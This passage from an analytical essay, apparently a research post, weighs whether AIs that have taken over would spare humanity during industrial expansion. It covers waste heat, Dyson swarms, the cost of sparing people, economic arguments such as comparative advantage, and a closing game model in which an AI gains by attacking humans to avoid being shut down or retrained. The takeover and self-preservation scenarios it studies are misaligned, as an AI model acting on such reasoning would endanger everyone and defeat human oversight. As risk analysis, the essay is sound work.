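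Even so, the total is small. All the plants on Earth would power the present human economy for about 25 years, and an economy that started at the same size and doubled every year would use them up in about four. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Another of Soares's commenters pointed out that plants took a long time to store this energy and that an AI could burn it only once. Someone replied that the AI might as well burn the plants anyway and then put solar panels on the cleared ground.

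Soares answers that the comparison with the Sun doesn't matter, because an AI can harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. His argument is sound for an AI that puts no value on living things, since the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. Christiano accepts that the AI could develop slightly faster this way, but calls the gain a rounding error. An AI therefore seems more likely to burn the biosphere while clearing land for other purposes than to clear land for the energy.

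Burning every plant would starve people rather than suffocate them. It would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air, but everything people eat comes from living things.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how much of this heat an Earth-like planet could take before it became uninhabitable. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaching Earth averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 238 watts, about 121,000 terawatts in total.

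Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humans use. If energy use kept doubling from that level, waste heat would overtake absorbed sunlight during the thirteenth doubling, since twelve doublings multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen multiply it by 8,192.

To stay at a steady temperature, Earth has to radiate as much energy as it takes in. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A planet that has to shed twice as much heat therefore becomes only about 19% hotter, because 1.19 to the fourth power is 2. But 19% of Earth's present average of 288 kelvin (15 °C) is a great deal. If *q* is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, the warming is

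Δ*T* = 288 × ((1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1)

The effects in this table are ones that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier studies.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Warming | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 °C | |
| 9% | 9 | 6 °C | Possible global collapse of biodiversity |
| 10% | 9 | 7 °C | |
| 18% | 10 | 12 °C | Heat stress makes large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals |
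| 72% | 12 | 42 °C | The planet may start to lose its water |
| 100% | 12.5 | 54 °C | |

The real warming would probably be greater because, as Balbi and Lingam point out, the formula ignores changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. At 1%, waste heat would add 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 they attribute to the greenhouse gases that people have added. Earth has already warmed by more than 0.7 °C since people began adding those gases. However, the oceans would delay the warming, since they take years to heat up near the surface and centuries at depth.

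Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era. At that rate, nine doublings would take more than three centuries, but an economy that doubled every year would complete them in nine years. Better efficiency would only delay the heating. If machines somehow released only a tenth as much heat for the same work, fewer than four doublings would cancel the gain.

The source of the energy matters more. Nuclear power and fossil fuels release heat that would have stayed stored, whereas solar panels mostly divert sunlight that the ground would have absorbed. Panels still warm the planet if they are darker than what they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels add 30% as much heat as a nuclear plant that supplies the same power. Covering all the land with them would warm Earth by eight or nine degrees, or somewhat less in practice, because clouds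 reflect much of the sunlight before it reaches the ground. To reach the lower rows of the table, an AI would need fusion or fission on an enormous scale, or power beamed from space.

Heat would eventually become a problem for the machines too, since computers need cooler surroundings to shed heat. This would give an AI a reason to move its industry into space, where it could keep adding radiators. But factories can run in heat that would kill crops and farm workers, so the AI's need for cooling would not make it stop expanding on Earth before people died.

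### Blocked sunlight

Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted more of it could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how to build one out of the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a sphere the size of its orbit with mirrors half a millimetre thick, so the solar system has enough material, which a commenter on Soares's post had questioned.

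The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels would power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines would turn it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, speeding up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. They argue that a major government could plausibly start a small version today, at great expense.

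People on Earth would notice little for most of that time. A swarm inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight roughly in proportion to the share of the sphere it covered, and that share would be tiny for decades. With the five-year delay for processing, most of the darkening would come between about the 32nd and the 36th year. The formula for waste heat also works for lost sunlight, with *q* negative. It gives a cooling of about 7.5 °C for a 10% loss of sunlight, which is more than the drop in the last ice age.

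Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze over, but that depends on what the AI did with the energy. Computers in orbit would release it as infrared radiation, some of which would still warm Earth. Energy spent on launching probes to other galaxies would be permanently lost. Farming would end in either case once the swarm was complete, because plants can't live on infrared light.

An AI could avoid darkening Earth by leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight or building it farther out. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a complete sphere only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. But such a sphere would send heat inward, and a large one would warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Thompson in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial sphere, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the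 Sun, that would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity, nearly 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. It would warm Earth by less than 3 °C. An AI could therefore collect this much energy without killing anyone, but only if it chose such a design to protect Earth or preferred it for other reasons.

In the longer run, the Sun might be at risk. *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains nearly all the material for computers within four light-years. Competing AIs would do it to get ahead of one another. A single AI, or a group acting as one, might be more reluctant to take steps that are hard to reverse, but the essay argues that it would probably still go ahead because it could later turn the machines into something else.

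### Why industry on Earth may be the greater danger

Christiano commented under Soares's post that "byproducts of rapid industrialization trash Earth's climate" was a much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. He gave little reason beyond finding it more intuitively plausible, but the figures above support his view.

One reason is that the warming would come sooner than the loss of sunlight. If an economy that ran on nuclear power doubled every year, its heat would warm Earth by six degrees within about ten years, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would leave Earth well lit for about thirty. An AI could build its swarm faster than they assume, but it would first need an industry on Earth able to send machines to Mercury, and that industry would already be giving off heat.

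The damage could also happen without a grand project or a single AI in charge. Whoever builds a Dyson swarm can decide whether Earth keeps its sunlight with one choice of layout, but waste heat and pollution come from every factory, so limiting them takes restraint by everyone who runs one. Greenblatt raises this problem for AIs in an industrial race. If they cannot coordinate, and sparing people would require any one of them to give up a substantial share of the resources, even an AI that would prefer to spare people may not do so.

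Christiano's ranking depends on industry staying on Earth while it grows several hundredfold. If an AI moved most of its factories into space early, Earth might never get very hot, and the swarm would be the main threat. If it relied on solar panels on the ground, the loss of farmland would come before serious warming. These are guesses about the order of events. The case for step 3 doesn't depend on that order, because growth that continues for long enough with no regard for people will take away something they need to survive.

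### Species that humans drove extinct

Proponents often point out that humans have already done this to other species. The Xerces blue was a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes. As the city grew, builders who had no wish to harm the butterfly covered the dunes with houses and streets, and nobody has seen it since the early 1940s.

The 2019 *Global Assessment* by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, found that humans had significantly altered three quarters of the world's land surface and driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the 16th century. About a million animal and plant species now face extinction, many within decades. Changes in land use have done more damage to nature on land in the past fifty years than any other cause. The 680 extinctions are weaker evidence for the analogy than they seem, because hunting and the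 animals that people brought to islands caused many of them. The Xerces blue is a closer match to extinction as a byproduct than the dodo is.

The figures are also evidence against a simple version of the analogy. Biologists have described more than 70,000 species of vertebrates, and about 1% of them have died out in five centuries of human expansion. Extinct species often had a small range or a special diet, like the Xerces blue butterfly, while rats, crows and pigeons do well in cities. Humans are more like rats than like the Xerces blue, since they live on every continent and can eat a wide range of foods.

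But rats survive our expansion partly because they need much the same conditions as we do. People maintain breathable air, liquid water, mild temperatures and fields of grain for themselves, and many other animals benefit. An AI's machines need none of these. This makes an AI's expansion more dangerous to us than ours has been to other animals, and it is the main reason to doubt that the survival rate of vertebrates so far is a good guide to our own.

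People also try to save species. In 1987, biologists captured the last wild California condors and bred them in captivity, and condors now live in the wild again. Horse numbers collapsed after the invention of the car, and Soares says the remaining horses are around because some people like them. An AI that was indifferent to us would have no such reason to keep us alive, but one that cared even slightly might save us, depending on what it would have to give up to do so.

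Unlike butterflies, humans can also fight back. They might slow an AI down or damage its factories while it was still weak. But in the scenario that proponents describe, the AI has taken over and resistance has failed by the time most of the expansion begins. People could still adapt by growing food under artificial light or living in cooled shelters, but they would need energy and materials that the AI would also have a use for.

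## What it would cost to spare humanity, and how much concern would be enough

Step 4 of the chain is the claim that an AI would have no sufficient reason to leave people the energy and materials they need. Whether a reason is sufficient depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare humanity. It would have to value people very highly to give up half its future for them, but a faint preference for having them around might be enough if it only had to give up a billionth.

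### The price of sunlight and the price of time

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that Earth stayed lit, it would lose that share of its power. Keeping people's bodies running would take much less. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts this at 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food under lamps might take a hundred times as much energy as the food contains, which would still be only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

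For an AI that wanted to spread beyond the Solar System, the larger loss would be time. Distant galaxies move away from us as space expands, and every year some of them become impossible to reach from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe today.

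The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year per year, measured against the galaxies inside it. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the sphere loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) gives the loss as about one part in five billion. A month's delay would therefore reduce the volume by about one part in 60 billion.

That is a tiny share of an enormous total. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how people might fare under superintelligence, uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of about 4 billion galaxies that spacecraft from here could colonise. If each has 100 billion stars, a month's delay means losing about 7 billion stars, a little less than one for each person alive. Leaving people the Sun for good would mean giving up one star.

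These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology implies, and Ord warns that the limits would need recalculating if it doesn't. An AI content with the Milky Way would lose no galaxies by waiting, only uncollected starlight. The Sun will shine for about five billion more years, so waiting a year would again lose about one part in five billion of its remaining light.

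Christiano, replying under Soares's post, guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. He thought that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year, or by only hours or days if progress were as fast as MIRI expects. By Ord's yearly figure, a delay of about two days would lose a trillionth of the total resources, and a delay of about five years would lose a billionth, so Christiano's range leaves plenty of room for error.

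### Earth, shelters and uploads

The length of the delay depends on what the AI is trying to save. Greenblatt distinguishes three possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the discussion under it. The third is uploading, or scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software.

| What the AI saves | What it has to do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a habitable planet | Build more of its industry in space | Probably less than a year's delay; under a billionth of all resources |
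| People, in shelters | Pause to house everyone before Earth becomes unlivable | Probably less than a month's delay; well under a billionth |
| People, as uploads | Scan everyone's brain before their bodies die | Perhaps a trillionth |

Greenblatt imagines an AI that expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, slows down as needed while it moves people in, and then resumes expanding. A month is enough only if that industry is already large. After doubling six times from its present size, the economy could produce in a month what humanity now produces in about five years, and its waste heat would have warmed Earth by less than a degree. Moving eight billion people, many of whom would refuse to go, might take longer than building the shelters.

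Greenblatt later wrote that rounding people up for scanning would cause about as much delay as rounding them up for shelters. If that is right, an AI would save little time by uploading people instead of sheltering them. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an even stingier AI, which would skip the scanning and keep only human genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would die, and the AI would recreate humanity when it was convenient.

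The options that would take the fewest resources are also the ones people would be least likely to call survival. Greenblatt counts an upload without consent as a death, unless the person would accept it after thinking it over. One of his readers suspected that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Another pointed out that an AI might store the uploads and never run them. Sparing humanity could also take more resources if the AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, because it would then have to protect whole ecosystems rather than just put eight billion humans in shelters.

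### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his post to rebut advocates of faster AI development who argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

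Rich people do sometimes pay for things that benefit others. A commenter who found the analogy compelling noted as a caveat that Jeff Bezos had recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and given them to the Smithsonian. Yudkowsky explains that his point was much narrower than a denial that Arnault had ever done any good. Whether Arnault spends $77 on a particular thing depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

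An agent has no reason to give up even a small amount of resources for something it doesn't want, and an indifferent AI by definition doesn't want humans to live. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want humans to live, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough to sustain them.

The analogy is less helpful for an AI that cares a little. Arnault harms nobody by keeping his $77, but an AI that closed the gap in its collectors would kill everyone. Few people believe Arnault would kill a stranger for $77. An indifferent agent would see no difference between refusing to give something away and killing to get it, but an agent with even weak scruples might.

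### Whether a mind would care slightly

Christiano objects that proponents argue about an AI that is indifferent to people and neglect whether it would have any preference about them, which is the question that decides the outcome. Sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a tiny preference would outweigh them. That preference could also be against people, since an AI that slightly disliked humans would lose almost nothing by killing them.

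Christiano expects minds to be messy enough for such preferences to be common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. A billionth is about $100,000 a year, which is less than people spend on helping monkeys. He thinks humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to protect the interests of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth must therefore expect it to be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we know.

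This is an inference from a single example, and perhaps a biased one. People may have singled out kindness because humans have it, then mistaken a human quirk for a general feature of minds. Christiano replied that the criticism would be fair if he had picked a trait such as love of art and predicted that AIs would share it. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so the question doesn't come from anything peculiar to humans. This answers the charge of bias, but the inference still rests on one example. He thought the evidence could lower the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans to 50%, but not to 10%.

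The human record also includes factory farming. People spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a small amount of kindness doesn't guarantee decent treatment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI's relation to people would be different, because farm animals suffer for being useful, and a superintelligence would have no use for humans that required treating them badly. According to the essay, a closer comparison would be humans deciding whether to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out when saving it was safe and required almost no resources.

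### Proportional and fixed concern

Suppose an AI does care. Let *R* be all the resources it could ever use and *c* the share of them it would lose by sparing people. Let *h* be the value it places on human survival, measured as the amount of resources it would give up for it. If every unit of resources is worth the same to the AI, it spares people when

*h* > *c* × *R*

The dispute about slight concern is mostly about how *h* changes as *R* grows. If the AI is willing to spend a fixed share of whatever it has, *h* grows with *R*, and only the shares matter. An AI willing to spend two billionths of its resources on human survival would give up one billionth whether it owned one star or a trillion galaxies. If *h* is a fixed amount, the loss from sparing humanity will exceed it once *R* is large enough.

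The table compares the two kinds of concern for an AI that could reach 4 billion galaxies. A billionth of its resources is 400 billion stars.

| What human survival is worth to the AI | Pays a billionth (five years' delay)? | Pays 7 billion stars (one month's delay)? |
|---|---|---|
| Two billionths of whatever it has | Yes | Yes |
| One galaxy, or 100 billion stars | No | Yes |
| One star | No | No |

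A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* proposed an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it gets to use as a gain of 1,000. The reader thought this was enough concern for the AI to slow its expansion. But the AI would wait for less than an hour, because it counts eight billion deaths as equal to losing 8 million stars, and waiting loses it about 7 billion stars a month.

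A commenter who objected to Greenblatt's reasoning compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper fills the pantry with peaches rather than setting aside 1% of it for apples. Likewise, an AI that could turn a galaxy into something it valued more than humans would do so every time. On this view, slight concern for humans would make a difference only if the AI's preferences had some special feature, such as a taste for variety.

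Greenblatt answers that he would call this a slight preference. By slight caring, he means being willing to actually spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He admits that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not care in this way, but he thinks people often do. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

His definition settles the arithmetic but leaves open how many AIs would meet it. Diminishing returns would be one way to do so. Suppose the value an AI gets from its resources grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. Losing a small share *c* then costs it

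ln *R* − ln(*R*(1 − *c*)) ≈ *c*

and *R* drops out. A fixed concern will now do, as long as it is worth more than a billionth on a scale where doubling all the AI's resources is worth about 0.7. An AI like this would always want more, as step 2 requires, and would still pay to spare people.

Critics doubt that a superintelligence would value resources this way. One commenter thought proportional concern described humans and minds made up of competing parts well, but was a bad fit for agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Another called the expectation "absolutely bonkers", because a mind that ignored the absolute size of things would be worse at many tasks. This second argument is weak, because an AI can count its factories correctly and still value the millionth one less than the first. The objection about reinforcement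 learning is more serious, because nobody knows how a superintelligence would weigh a galaxy, and people are poor evidence because they have never faced a choice on that scale.

Humanity might also be only one of the AI's many minor concerns. If the AI set aside 1% of its resources for these concerns and divided that equally, each would get at least a billionth of the total only if there were no more than 10 million concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, so humanity's share could be above or below a billionth.

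### An AI in a hurry

A month's delay matters very little only if the AI is patient. Many agents discount the future, meaning they value a result less the longer they have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a month's delay multiplies the value of everything that follows by 1.05^(−1/12), or 0.996. This 0.4% reduction is about 240 million times as large as the reduction for an AI that cares only about the galaxies it loses.

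| Yearly discount rate | Wait that halves a result's value | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 700 years | 0.008% |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | One millionth |
| 0.0000012% | 58 million years | One billionth |

The claim that a month's delay loses less than a billionth of the value the AI could obtain assumes that the AI is very patient. It must value a result 58 million years from now at least half as much as the same result today.

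Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might let people die despite caring slightly about them. He points out that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would gain less from a victory that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. That lowers the overall danger, but it doesn't help people once an impatient AI has taken over.

Impatience also affects how easily a small change in an AI's concern would change the outcome for humans. A patient AI with proportional concern would keep people alive without giving them much if it cared enough to leave them anything from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources. The top of that range is a million times the bottom, so survival would not be as fragile as a reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thought, with a little less concern meaning extinction and a little more meaning real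 power for humans. An AI with a 5% discount rate, however, would need four million times the concern at the bottom of that range before it would wait even a month.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

An AI that cared slightly about people might prefer to change them rather than preserve them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even committed conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could. An AI might edit humans for similar reasons. It might also grant every wish within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for everyone's destruction. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

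Soares used himself as an example in his exchange with Christiano. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could raise them to a higher state in which they learned the meaning of friendship. Christiano replied that ordinary people who are trying to help a creature will notice if it hates their help and try something else. Soares was thinking of a subtler failure, in which the creatures agree to each small change and end up in a state they would never have chosen.

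Another participant, Oliver Habryka, doubted that concern for existing people would survive much reflection. A mind that thought hard about kindness might see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. Habryka thought his own values would probably lead him to the same conclusion. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would kill people who wanted to go on living.

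These objections are stronger reasons to doubt a good future than to doubt survival. People whom an AI had edited, confined or misgoverned would still be alive, and only some of the examples end with everyone dead. The exchange made Soares slightly readier to believe that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, though he committed only to a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. The greater danger to survival is that an AI might accept a substitute for humans that takes fewer resources. A commenter noted that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet, and an AI that liked having contented humans around might likewise be satisfied with crude simulations of them.

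Soares thinks making an AI care slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully, because there are so many ways to go wrong. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and making it care more is a small part of the problem. As one of Greenblatt's critics pointed out, if slight concern of the right kind came easily, developers could strengthen it. Christiano answers that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone trying to make them so, and that an AI could likewise come to care by accident, even if nobody knows how to make it care on purpose. His answer seems right, but developers would still have to find this concern inside the AI and confirm that it was the right sort before they could strengthen it.

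### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimated probabilities from these considerations, assuming in every case that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and every number in them is a guess.

He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, including cases where outside parties would pay them to do it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive fails. The AIs might be impatient, might be in an industrial race with one another, or might never get around to it, since human organisations are bad at looking after priorities this small. He lowers the 20% to 15% because the AIs might care much more than slightly. That leaves a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that people are spared. He lowers the remaining 28% chance that they are not spared to about 25%, because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

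| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | Not given | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, mostly in the takeover or the expansion. That adds another 26%, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

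He later became somewhat less optimistic, raising the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35% and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. Much of his hope depended on AIs being paid to keep people alive. He gave only a 35% chance that they would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it.

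The total depends heavily on that number, because Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AIs have no motive to spare people. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but doubts that anyone would pay has to raise his 15% chance of no adequate motive to 65%, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about two thirds. The reader who proposed the AI that counts deaths and stars was more pessimistic, and couldn't put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit", for any reason including payment, above 10–15%. The same arithmetic then gives a chance of extinction of more than 85%. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

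## Whether people would be worth keeping alive for what they can offer

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if they were more useful to it than the food, energy and land they use would be.

Economists have known for two centuries that trade can be worthwhile even when one side does every job better than the other. A superintelligence that did every job better than people could therefore still have a reason to trade with them.

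### Hot dogs and buns

According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, then argues that people expect too much of the law.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
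| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and works less than it would have without the trade. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain by trading at two buns per hot dog.

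The sums are correct, but they depend on Sylvania continuing to exist. Freedonia gains one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could easily invade and use Sylvania's land to save itself two hours, it would gain more by invading. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

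A seller also has to beat the competition. Bernard Arnault might enjoy an Oreo enough to pay $77 for it, but he won't pay you that while a shop sells them for less. An AI that could build robots could always have them do the work instead of people. It would keep people for their work only if using them instead of robots saved it more than it could make from the resources they need to live.

### Wages that don't cover food

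Suppose a machine can do a day's human work on one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Its owner would never pay a person more than the price of that electricity for the same work. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the person would starve on those wages, even if they still had a comparative advantage at something.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. He divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but it can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. As computing power becomes abundant, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. The wage for that work settles at

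wage = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to replace the worker and *A* is what a unit of computing power adds to output. Supplementary work that machines leave to people pays less than this, since otherwise machines would do it too. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might eventually exist. Even at the higher figure for brains, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

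He also explains why comparative advantage would not reserve certain jobs for people. When one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods itself, and its own production costs set the price. A vast Freedonia would give 2.25 buns for a hot dog, the most it could give without losing from the trade. That price is excellent for Sylvania, but Freedonia would be no worse off if Sylvania disappeared.

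Restrepo is fairly optimistic about pay. He proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could always produce things in the old way. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers producing without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to compete for them with an economy of machines. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that people would collect the rent on land because they own it. After an AI takeover, though, people would own land only if the AI let them keep it.

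Other models give worse results for wages, even while people are in charge. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which machines learn to do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the machines can do everything. If the machines need only five years, the collapse comes after about three. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment that helps people with their remaining tasks, which raises them. In one simulation wages collapse and later recover, because machines never learn to do a long tail of tasks. That case is the least relevant here, since a superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything.

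### What happened to the horses

New technology was good for horses for a long time. A horse can tow about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as it can pull in a cart, so some observers expected horses to lose work when England began building many canals around 1750. But cheap transport created so much new traffic that demand for horses held steady or grew, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

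Engines were different because they replaced the horse instead of making it more productive. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, lists almost 26 million of these animals in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by the farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026). For some jobs, a tractor cut a farmer's operating costs per acre by as much as half compared with mules.

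The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012), wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed as machines took over their work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

Horses kept some niche uses. About a third of American farms still worked a horse or mule in 1956, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year. Niches like these supported a small fraction of the old population. A horse without work still had value as material. By 1956, nearly half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were being slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

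Unlike horses, people own property, so a person whose labour is worthless can live on rent or savings. But this only helps if whoever holds power respects human property.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls or chasing other insects off crops. Grace is answering the common retort that AIs won't trade with people because "we don't trade with ants". A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

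People don't trade with ants mainly because they can't explain an offer to them. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply.

Grace's point is a good one against the slogan, but she acknowledges its limits. Ants can do some things that people can't, but AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people can. She expects people would then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She hopes we would keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument about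 ants, in which an AI always has something better to do with its time and so might leave the lesser jobs to us. Restrepo's wage formula then gives the most it would pay us for them.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly as a reply to Grace. He argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms "into an even better trading partner", or into a drone that works without payment. He compares people to cows, which farmers keep because nobody can yet turn the same ingredients into something more useful. If lab-grown meat becomes cheap, the number of cows may collapse.

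Although the argument is put in terms of atoms, it doesn't depend on exotic technology, because an AI could get the same result by giving a worker's land and energy to a robot. Soares's reply does depend on timing. An AI that took over before it had enough robots would need people to run its power stations and chip factories, so it would have a selfish reason to keep many of them alive, but only until it had built replacements.

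### Contracts instead of war

People could also offer an AI peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use law and game theory to argue that governments should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because AIs would then find trade more attractive than war.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which humans and an AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. The payoffs in the game are arbitrary numbers, and only their order affects the result.

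| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AI and the humans face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The AI scores more by attacking, whether or not the humans attack. If they do, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

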